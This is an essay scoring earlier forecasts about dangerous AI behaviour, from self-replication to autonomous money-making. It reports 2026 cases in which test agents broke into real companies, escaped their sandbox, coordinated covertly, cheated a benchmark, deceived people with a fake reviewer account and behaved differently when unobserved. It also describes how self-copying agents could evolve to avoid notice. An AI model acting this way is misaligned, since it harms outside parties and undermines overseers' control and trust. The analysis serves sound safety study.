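- take steps to spread itself, or to get around attempts to curtail its activities;
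- hack or carry out cyberattacks.

There is now little doubt that agents have behaved as the question describes. In 2026 agents broke into outside systems, and Moody (2026) describes a British government test in which agents created fake human identities and used them for social engineering. The leading companies' models also cost far more than $10 million.

The answer then depends on whether "system" means a model or a single running copy of it. Testers disable a running copy when they stop an agent that has broken into something. If this counts, the answer is almost certainly "yes" already. But the $10 million condition suggests that "system" means the model, since a single running copy costs far less. On this reading, a "yes" requires a documented case of a company trying to withdraw or delete the model itself, not just ending a test or adding safeguards.

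The criteria also don't require the attempt to be a response to the behavior, only to come after it. AI companies often retire old models to save money. If a model hacked a server in 2026 and its developer switched it off for that reason in 2029, the case would satisfy the literal wording, but we would learn almost nothing about danger from it.

Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous, they pointed out, may picture an alarming "yes", such as an AI that resists powerful governments, while a skeptic pictures one where the criteria are "only technically true". The forecasts of 30% and 5% may therefore differ partly because the forecasters imagined different events. The label "power-seeking" makes this worse. Moody criticizes the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism when applied to agents, and "power-seeking" has a similar flaw.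 An agent that hacks a server to finish an assigned task has shown one of the listed behaviors without showing any general tendency to gather power.

### AI that writes better AI unasked

The fourth danger question was whether, by 2030, an AI would write "AI software that is better at writing AI software" without being asked and deploy it without permission. The medians were 10% and 2%. Nearly all of the 22 participants agreed that this would be a bad sign, and only one said it would make no difference to their estimate of existential risk.

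Agents have moved a long way towards the ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

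However, people asked for most of this research. The question requires an AI to start the work without being asked and then deploy the result without permission, and no known case clearly meets both conditions. The first condition may become harder to meet as companies hand over more of their research to AI, because an agent with standing instructions to improve a company's training code has arguably been asked.

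On the other hand, the question sets no minimum for how much better the new software must be. An agent might qualify if it improved its own scaffold overnight, while working on something else, and restarted itself with the new version. Probably neither group of forecasters had such a small event in mind.

### Interim scores

All four danger questions were still open on 5 December 2026, so only conditional scores are possible. These are the Brier scores of each group's median forecast, with the concerned group first:

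| Question | Forecasts | Scores if yes | Scores if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replication, resources and evasion (one hour) | 25% / 1% | 0.5625 / 0.9801 | 0.0625 / 0.0001 |
| Same, ten-minute version | 40% / 1% | 0.3600 / 0.9801 | 0.1600 / 0.0001 |
| 10,000 deaths or $10 billion | 17% / 3% | 0.6889 / 0.9409 | 0.0289 / 0.0009 |
| Disabling a system after power-seeking | 30% / 5% | 0.4900 / 0.9025 | 0.0900 / 0.0025 |
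| AI writes and deploys better AI | 10% / 2% | 0.8100 / 0.9604 | 0.0100 / 0.0004 |

The lack of a "yes" so far is only very weak evidence for the skeptics. By early December, about 46% of the time between the end of the study and the close of 2030 had passed. (For the ten-minute questions, "by 2030" might mean the start of that year, in which case the figure is 53%.) Suppose that a "yes" on the replication question was equally likely to come at any time. A 25% forecast for the whole period then implies a chance of

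1 − 0.75^0.46 ≈ 12%

that it would have come by now, and a 1% forecast implies about 0.5%. So the concerned group gave roughly an 88% chance to what has actually happened, and the skeptics gave 99.5%. Those numbers are too close to separate the groups. They would be closer still for anyone who expected agents to keep improving, because most of the chance of a "yes" would then fall late in the period.

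Under the Brier score, the concerned group has the better expected score on a question if the probability of a "yes" is higher than the average of the two groups' forecasts. That average is 13% for replication and evasion, 10% for the disaster, 17.5% for disabling a system, and 6% for AI that writes better AI.

The chance of a "yes" on replication and evasion now looks higher than 13%. Agents improved quickly at Palisade's replication test, and evaluators have four more years to reach a verdict on evasion. The skeptics' 1% therefore looks too low, though a "no" is still quite possible. A "yes" on disabling a system also looks more likely than 17.5%, but largely because the question is loosely worded. The other two questions are harder to judge.

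If all four questions resolve "no" (counting replication once, with the one-hour forecasts), the concerned group will average 0.048 and the skeptics 0.001, both good scores. One "yes" would usually put the concerned group ahead. If only the question about disabling a system resolved "yes", the concerned group would average 0.148 and the skeptics 0.226. The exception is the question about AI that writes better AI. If only that one resolved "yes", the skeptics would stay slightly ahead, at 0.241 to 0.248, because the concerned group didn't expect it either.

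The Brier score also penalizes extreme confidence rather lightly. If the replication question resolves "yes", a skeptic who said 1% will score 0.98, and one who said 0.0001% will score almost exactly 1.00. The gap is much larger with a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Ignoring the minus sign, the penalties would be 4.6 and 13.8, against 1.4 for someone who said 25%. A forecast of 0.0001% means that such an event happens one time in a million, so a "yes" ought to count heavily against it.

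These scores would be weak evidence about AI safety researchers or superforecasters in general. With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and a couple of different recruits could have moved it considerably. The institute also chose the participants because they disagreed, so people with middling views are missing. Rosenberg and colleagues checked how much chance might have affected their ranking of the cruxes by repeatedly resampling the participants, and found that many questions were not reliably better than others. They also stressed that many forecasters had little confidence in their own numbers.

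### The mathematics question

One event the study asked about has since happened, which allows a rough check on the two groups' judgment. The study asked whether by 2030 an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, which carry prizes of $1 million each. The concerned group put the probability at 10% and the skeptics at 20%.

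On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found by working with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed the proof.

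The question counts an AI as "responsible" for a solution if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that somebody identified the key pieces using prompts to an AI system. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That fits the criterion fairly well, since the AI doesn't have to work alone. The criterion may have been met even earlier, because in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is also on the Millennium list.

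The skeptics were closer, with a Brier score of 0.64 against 0.81 for the concerned group, but a 50% forecast would have beaten both. Both groups underestimated AI on this question, which was settled more than three years before the deadline.

The result counts against the idea that the skeptics simply expected AI to stall. They were also slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about AI writing long programs without bugs (70% against 65%), though less optimistic about robots and about AI's skill at forecasting. They gave low probabilities of danger largely because they generally expected people to keep control of AI for a long time and thought society would respond well to early signs of harm, and a proof about prime numbers doesn't test either belief.

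Both groups were too cautious about mathematics, which may be some evidence that they were too cautious about replication, since planning and hacking also benefit from better reasoning. But the mathematics question could be settled in 2026 only because the answer was "yes", so its result is not a fair guide to how the study's other questions will turn out.

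## Prediction markets on self-spreading AI and break-ins

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study spent eight weeks on their answers. On Manifold and Metaculus, anyone with an account could answer much shorter questions about two of the same dangers, AI that copies itself and AI that breaks into computers. Of the three such questions open in 2023, one resolved "no" at its deadline. Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 probably met the conditions of the second, more than six years before its deadline. The answer to the third depends on what counts as "rogue".

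### What the questions required

Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required AI software on one computer to install AI software on a second against its owner's will, and the AI on the second to do the same to a third. The AI also had to be in charge of the malware, writing code and executing commands to spread. A simple virus would not count.

In replies to traders, the creator ruled out demonstrations at hacking conferences, because the AI had to spread without the consent of the computers' owners. Hijacked computers that only got instructions from an AI running elsewhere would not count either. The creator wanted the AI itself to run on many machines, which would make it harder to shut down, and thought it almost impossible to tell whether a network of hijacked computers was run by an AI or by a person using AI to automate it. The market must have opened before 1 January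 2024, because that date was mistakenly set as its original closing date.

The creator of Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* clarified its wording on 2 April 2023, three days after AutoGPT's release. The question resolves "yes" only if a model close to the best of its day causes or attempts "significant harm" without anyone having trained it to cause harm, and the incident becomes public. Examples included a computer assistant that installs hidden software to switch itself back on and a chatbot that hacks into the servers it runs on. The creator excluded the case of a student who deliberately trains an AI to escape from toy test environments, even if it then escapes from a real one, because the question was about "spontaneously developing harmful goals", not unexpected ability.

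The Metaculus question asked whether, before 2033, anyone would report that an AI system had independently gained unauthorized access to another computer system. Manifold's copy, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, reprints the background text. According to that text, hackers already used AI as a tool, but no AI was known to have acted "independently (ie. without human guidance)". Actions that an AI's creators might not have predicted were of particular interest. The Metaculus question has a lower number than the one about serious harm that Metaculus opened on 14 May 2023, so it probably dates from that spring or earlier.

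The earliest forecasts available for these questions date from after 2023. Metaculus forecasters put unauthorized access before 2033 at 91% in September 2024, and a Metaculus page from the following month showed 95%. The rogue AI question stood at 89% in July 2025. These forecasters had seen one or two more years of progress, so it would be wrong to score their numbers as 2023 forecasts. We can still work out which answers would have scored well.

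The malware question is easy to score because it resolved "no". A trader who said 5% in 2023 would get a Brier score of 0.0025, and one who said 40% would get 0.16. The question's creator had bet on "yes". Scores on the other two questions depend on what happened in 2026.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Staff found a fourth case in August. Anthropic analyzed the incidents at length in September, after searching about 481 million transcripts and finding nothing else as serious.

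All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises, had left a connection open after a misunderstanding with Anthropic. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

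The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. In the exercise, it found instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Opening an account there took it more than a thousand actions. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and tried to get money to pay for one before finding a disposable email service that worked.

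Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new uploads. One leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that uploading it to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but its later reasoning returned to the view that everything was a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

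In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account, although it had noted in its reasoning that the website and its users were real.

After 24 hours, the test system shut down the machine that an unreleased research model was targeting. The model then scanned about 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's systems, and stopped once it recognized that the company was real. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

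Meta's case became public on 5 August. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the Muse Spark 1.1 model breached a company and changed its internal systems. Gold reported for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

Google's Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular that was accidentally connected to the internet. Kerns (2026) explains in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the test's fictional company shared its name with a real one. The models found login details for two of the companies in public software repositories and guessed the third company's password. Google said that in each case the model stopped when it determined that it was inside a real company's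 systems, and that it took no information.

Google learned of the break-ins in late July and decided it did not need to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. By then, it was one of the few leading AI companies that had not admitted to such a lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

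Irregular's tests also led an OpenAI model to attack a real website, so the same contractor was involved in incidents at four companies. These incidents are therefore weaker evidence of widespread carelessness than four unrelated failures would be, but they are better evidence about the models, because systems from four developers all attacked real targets when given a similar opening.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) noted that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agent had independently exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, rather than using a connection left open by mistake. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a difficult hacking benchmark, each meant to work alone. Redwood Research and METR (2026) investigated the incident and found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned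 message board, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark, according to Fortune (2026). They also developed a hierarchy. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how one agent, as its computing budget ran low, passed its work to a fresh agent with more budget left, which then assigned jobs to the others.

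### Whether the agents were rogue

In July, Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed and seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. But in September it called the models' behavior misaligned, because they had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless in pursuit of the flag.

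The main evidence comes from replaying parts of the runs. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning only about 1% of the time. Anthropic also edited the record at the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

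Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder that only the named systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, already described the company as real, so more proof that it was real changed little. But a notice on the site prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction to stay away cut it to zero. Its failure was that it hardly ever checked whether it had permission.

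Google reached a much milder verdict, that "the model acted appropriately". That standard is lenient, because the model stopped only after it had guessed a real company's password and logged in, though stopping is better than deleting a stranger's account.

Several commentators thought the real failures were human. Kerns attributed Google's case to human error. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security firm Sophos, argued that the OpenAI break-in was more about containment than about an attacker, and that Anthropic's disclosure held the same lessons. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* pointed out that none of the hacks would have happened if people had not told the models to hack something.

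Some of Anthropic's evidence supports them. The early version of Opus 4.6 kept trying to quit. In replays where the research model had a working way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always took it within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Agents with a secret agenda would be unlikely to give up so readily. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. (Mythos 5 was, however, about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that the people running the test would not read its answer.)

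The strongest evidence against a purely human explanation comes from hacking tests that AISI ran in late July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI deliberately provided internet access for these tests. According to Willison's summary, Mythos 5 mistook a real open-source project for part of its task and tried to get malicious code into it. When somebody warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It told these lies to real people because it was still trying to solve the exercise.

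"Reckless" therefore describes Anthropic's four incidents better than "rogue". The models persisted with their task well past the point where a sensible person would have stopped to ask, but they did not turn against the people who had assigned it. "Rogue" fits the Hugging Face attack better, since those agents broke out of their test environment and organized themselves in a way OpenAI had tried to prevent.

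The problem may also be partly fixable. Models train largely in simulated environments, and Anthropic suspects this is why they tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. Anthropic also trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, which it now considers a mistake. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

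### Scoring the access and rogue questions

Here is how each incident compares with the two questions that were still open in 2026:

| Incident | Independent unauthorized access | Rogue AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's four cases | Probably yes | Doubtful, since the goal came from the exercise |
| Meta | Probably yes | Too few details to judge |
| Google | Probably yes | No; the models stopped and took nothing |
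| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Probably yes |
| AISI's test | Weak; the attack mostly failed | Arguable, because the agent deceived people |

The answer to the access question depends on how one reads "independently". In the Irregular tests, people told the models to break into a machine but did not choose the real victims or guide the models during the runs. A strict reader could say that an instruction to hack is guidance. That objection is much weaker for the Hugging Face incident, because the agents' assigned task did not include attacking an outside company. The research group Epoch AI described that incident as AIs independently taking offensive action. Metaculus could still rule differently, but by ordinary standards the answer became "yes" in July 2026.

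On that reading, anyone who gave the question less than even odds in 2023 did worse than a coin toss. The event was not early by the standards of later forecasters, though. In October 2024 they gave 95% with 8.2 years to go. If they thought a break-in equally likely at any time, they expected an even chance of one within

8.2 × ln 2 / ln 20 ≈ 1.9 years,

or by about September 2026. The first report came in July. Nothing had qualified by the end of 2024, because Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), which asked the same thing with a 2025 deadline, resolved "no".

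A newer question, Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), drew much later dates. It opened in May 2025 and concerns systems outside an AI's "designated environment". That July, its 14 forecasters had a median of 10 July 2028 and gave a 25% chance to dates before 30 January 2027. By November, their median was 11 months later, in June 2029. The earliest known break-in, by the early version of Opus 4.6, came about two months after that November forecast. OpenAI's disclosure came about 8 months after the forecast, which, going by the question's title, was about a fifth of the 43 months or so that the median implied.

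The two Metaculus forecasts were hard to reconcile even at the time. If the yearly chance is constant, a median of June 2029 implies about a 75% chance by the end of 2032, yet the older question stood at 95% on the same day. Different people probably answered each question, and those asked for a date may have thought about obstacles that those given a distant deadline ignored.

The rogue AI question is harder to settle. In the Hugging Face attack, leading models escaped from their test environment, which closely resembles the creator's example of a chatbot hacking its way out. Breaking into a company's live systems could also reasonably count as significant harm. But the creator wanted harmful goals to arise spontaneously, and these agents carried out the attack to score well on a benchmark that people had given them.

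That distinction may not matter much, because the creator had promised to interpret "attempts" liberally and intended to count bad security advice even from a chatbot that had no plan. "Yes" therefore seems the better answer. A 2023 forecast of 90% would then score 0.01, and one of 20% would score 0.64. If the creator requires a goal unrelated to the assigned task, the question stays open.

### Self-spreading AI outside tests

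None of these break-ins would have satisfied the malware question, even with a later deadline. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 machines, but it was ordinary malicious code, and the model did not spread with it. OpenAI had started all of the Hugging Face attackers, and none had copied itself onto other people's computers. Models did spread from server to server in Palisade's laboratory tests, but the question's creator had excluded laboratories.

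Criminals have come closer in some respects. In September 2026, Google's threat researchers described an attacker who broke into an organization's cloud systems and then used several AI agents to steal login details. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed technical problems without an operator. But a person made the first break-in and set up the agents, and the agents did not install further copies of themselves.

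The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted in October, thought the behavior in the OpenAI incidents could lead to a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. Agents in separate test environments had left one another instructions in shared storage, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. If personal agents read one another's emails and shared documents, a malicious instruction could spread between them in the same way. Such a worm wouldn't meet the criterion in the 2023 question, which requires the AI on one machine to install AI on the next, because its victims would already be running AI. It would still do much of the damage that made people worry about self-spreading AI.

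### Agents made of text files

The malware question also does not cover the replicators described in *Personality Self-Replicators*, the March 2026 essay about OpenClaw agents. These replicators copy only their text files and keep using an AI company's model. The question's creator excluded this arrangement, though it is probably the easiest way for an agent to spread. A trader who bet "no" in 2023 could therefore have been right without anticipating the more likely route.

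The essay's most interesting argument is that agents could evolve. An agent can change its own defining files, so copies will gradually differ. Some changes will make a copy better at finding money, avoiding notice or making further copies, and those versions will become more common. Over time the population could get better at spreading, even if nobody intends it, the underlying model doesn't improve and the agents don't "really" want to survive.

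However, evolution would need many generations, and each copy has to keep running long enough to make others. If most copies run out of money within days or break themselves with a bad edit, selection would have little effect. The underlying language model also limits how capable any version can become. The essay accepts this limit and proposes testing whether an agent can keep itself running on a hosting service for a week, which would be a good place to start.

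Such agents could be hard to find, because a copy on a rented server would look much like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. The essay predicts harm on the scale of computer viruses, through scams, phishing, spam and stolen computing time, and describes this as far less serious than a powerful model escaping with its own weights. Viruses can still be hard to eliminate. Police from eight countries seized the servers behind the Emotet malware in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year.

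A later market, Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, has broader criteria. It copies a Metaculus question about whether an AI system based on a language model or similar technology will replicate itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030. At least 10 of the devices must belong to other people or companies, and at least one copy must make copies of its own. The AI must not depend on continued human control, but somebody may release it on purpose. Text-file agents might qualify, because the criteria don't require the model to run on each device.

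In April 2025, 18 traders put the chance of this at 82%. Spread evenly over the time remaining, that implied about a 45% chance by early December 2026. The forecast is bold because the event requires dozens of machines, while the 2023 question required only three, but it is much more plausible given that a deliberate release counts.

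## Mustafa Suleyman's million-dollar test

An agent on rented servers can run only while somebody pays for them, and in 2023 several people proposed judging agents by whether they could make money. The best-known proposal came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI. Fortune (2023) reported the idea on 20 June, and Suleyman (2023) published the terms in July in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. An AI would start with $100,000 and have "a few months" to make $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could still approve various points, open the bank account and sign documents.

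Under the test's terms, the $1 million could be either sales or profit. A shop with a 10% margin could sell $1 million of goods and earn only $100,000. In January 2026, Suleyman described the test as legally turning $100,000 into $1 million, according to Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. That implies a gain of $900,000, which would require the money to grow by about 47% a month for six months.

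Suleyman gave several dates over the years:

- In the July 2023 article, an AI that could pass "could be as little as two years away".
- In *The Coming Wave*, his book of September 2023, he thought an AI would do it within a year with a little human help, and probably without any help in three to five years. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage and calls it his most interesting forecast.
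- In January 2024 he was "pretty sure" that such abilities would be cheap and widely available within five years, as Mok (2024), in *Google DeepMind cofounder says AI can act like an entrepreneur and inventor*, reported.
- In February 2026, by then head of Microsoft AI, he expected models to pass that year, according to a summary of a *Financial Times* interview, Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026).

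Suleyman meant the test as both a milestone and a warning. He argued that an AI able to run a business could also hack a rival's core systems or help seize territory, and that there should probably be a pause before anyone released one.

### Why earning money was a warning sign

Amjad Masad, the chief executive of Replit, had made a simpler proposal in April 2023: "The ultimate test for an LLM agent is to make money." Zvi Mowshowitz took it up in *On AutoGPT* and asked what would follow if an agent passed. If it could earn more than it cost to run, without some tight limit on the scale, how far would it be from reinvesting its gains and seeking resources and power? He thought the answer depended on how much direction the agent needed at the start, and on whether its method would keep working when conditions changed. (ARC Evals made earning money one part of its definition of ARA a few months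 later.)

Mowshowitz also asked whether anyone would commit in advance to treating this as a fire alarm, an event that should make people start to worry. If they already expected it to happen soon, he suggested, perhaps they should worry now. The arithmetic supports him. Take someone who is 90% sure that agents will soon make money, and who would then put the risk of a catastrophe at 20%, but otherwise at 2%. That person's estimate today should be

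0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%,

so the alarm itself should add very little.

One of his readers thought it mattered more how the agent made the money. An agent that profited from small price differences between markets would be only slightly alarming, but one that made money by changing what people do, for example by planting a false story that sets off a wave of selling, would be a "HUGE RED WAILING fire alarm".

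### Project Vend

The first well-documented attempt to let an agent run a real business was much more modest. For about a month in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

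The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, invented a payment account, and gave a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned the discount, the agent announced a plan to end it, then brought discounts back within days. It also apparently mistook itself for a person for a night and a morning, and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods.

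The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared as the project expanded to New York and London. Newer models helped, as did better tools, such as a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. A second agent, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80% but approved requests for lenient treatment of customers eight times as often as it refused them.

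People still delivered goods, approved every purchase and rescued the agents from bad deals. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Anthropic suspected that training models to be helpful had made them behave like friends of the customer. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* also exploited this when they tested a machine that had started with $1,000. According to Futurism, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

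### Simulated vending machines

Agents do much better in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the best-known test, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 turned $500 into an average of $11,182, according to TechFeed.

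This is a 22-fold increase, more than twice the growth that Suleyman asked for, although it took a year. But one vending machine can sell only a limited number of drinks, so an agent that started with $100,000 could not expect to finish with $2.2 million. Mowshowitz had this sort of limit on scale in mind. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, and Opus 5 made around 18% of that.

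Some of the simulated profits would also be illegal in reality. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that agents began to coordinate prices in a version where they compete and can email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, soon sold below it, and finished first with about $7,400. Opus 5 came second with about $7,000.

### Real businesses in 2026

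In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent $100,000, the same starting sum as in Suleyman's test. The agent, Luna, runs on Claude models and also received a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but had also muddled the schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely, and in September the shop was still losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

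Andon Labs says its businesses have no human "decision-makers", although people do the physical work (Fortune, 2026). In practice there are exceptions, such as when Luna recommended firing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Humans reviewed that decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

A café in Stockholm did no better. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. It arranged the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. Within about a month it had spent over $16,000 and sold only $5,700 of food and drink, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some of the early spending was for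 setting up, but by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

Shops and cafés are hard businesses for people too, and an agent might do better selling something online. The newest experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, tested this. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and launched five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and email. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. One that printed funeral programs made two sales and lost $503. Another, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177. Astra sold nothing but came first, with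 an average loss of $89, because it spent little.

Few human founders would make a profit in their first three days either, and the rules banned unsolicited messages, which many small firms use to find their first customers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what these models could earn in six months, but better evidence that they can't yet reliably make quick money online.

### Truth Terminal

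Truth Terminal was the AI that came closest to Suleyman's numbers, though it never ran a business. It was a language model that Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, set up to post on X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, half the starting capital that Suleyman allowed. That October, somebody else created a joke cryptocurrency based on the account's posts, Truth Terminal promoted it, and people sent some to its wallet. As the price rose, the wallet's contents became worth more than $1 million on paper, about three months after Andreessen sent the Bitcoin.

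The model doesn't pass Suleyman's test, since it had no product, manufacturer or shop. It is harder to say whether the model acquired resources. Its money came as gifts, but charities and street musicians also live on gifts, and we would normally say that they acquire resources. People also gave the money because of what the model wrote. By the standard of Mowshowitz's reader, this is a more worrying way to get rich than selling a product, because it worked by influencing people.

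However, Ayrey controlled the wallet and had the final say over the posts. Truth Terminal couldn't use the money to rent a server or pay for a copy of itself without his permission, so it seems best to say that it attracted resources that Ayrey held. This is only somewhat reassuring, because he could have removed the restriction by giving the agent the password.

Luck also matters, because thousands of joke cryptocurrencies fail and people remember the one that made an AI rich. Manifold's question *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* limits the AI's starting money to $100 and excludes income from gambling or similar activities, because someone could otherwise run many agents and wait for one to win. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of a big win, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if none has any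 skill. Traders put the chance of a yes at 11% in December 2025, shortly before the question's deadline.

### Scoring Suleyman's dates

*The Coming Wave* clearly overestimated the pace of progress when it forecast that an AI would pass the test within a year with a little human help. That year ended in September 2024, and no AI is known to have passed by December 2026, more than three years after the book came out. Even Truth Terminal's windfall came a month after the deadline. Suleyman gave no probability, but the Brier score is 0.49 if "I think it will be done" means 70%, and 0.81 if it means 90%.

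"As little as two years" is harder to fault, because it gives the earliest plausible date, not the expected one. A reader who took it as a prediction for July 2025 would have been wrong. The forecast of full autonomy within three to five years is open until September 2028. The February 2026 forecast had less than four weeks left on 5 December, and since the test takes months, an AI that passes in time would already have to be well into it.

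Later forecasters were more skeptical. In November 2025, the 58 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) put the chance that an AI will pass before 2030 at 17.8%. Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* had an earlier deadline, August 2026, allowed 12 months for the attempt, and stood at 15% in April 2025. If no qualifying case turns up, that forecast's Brier score will be about 0.02.

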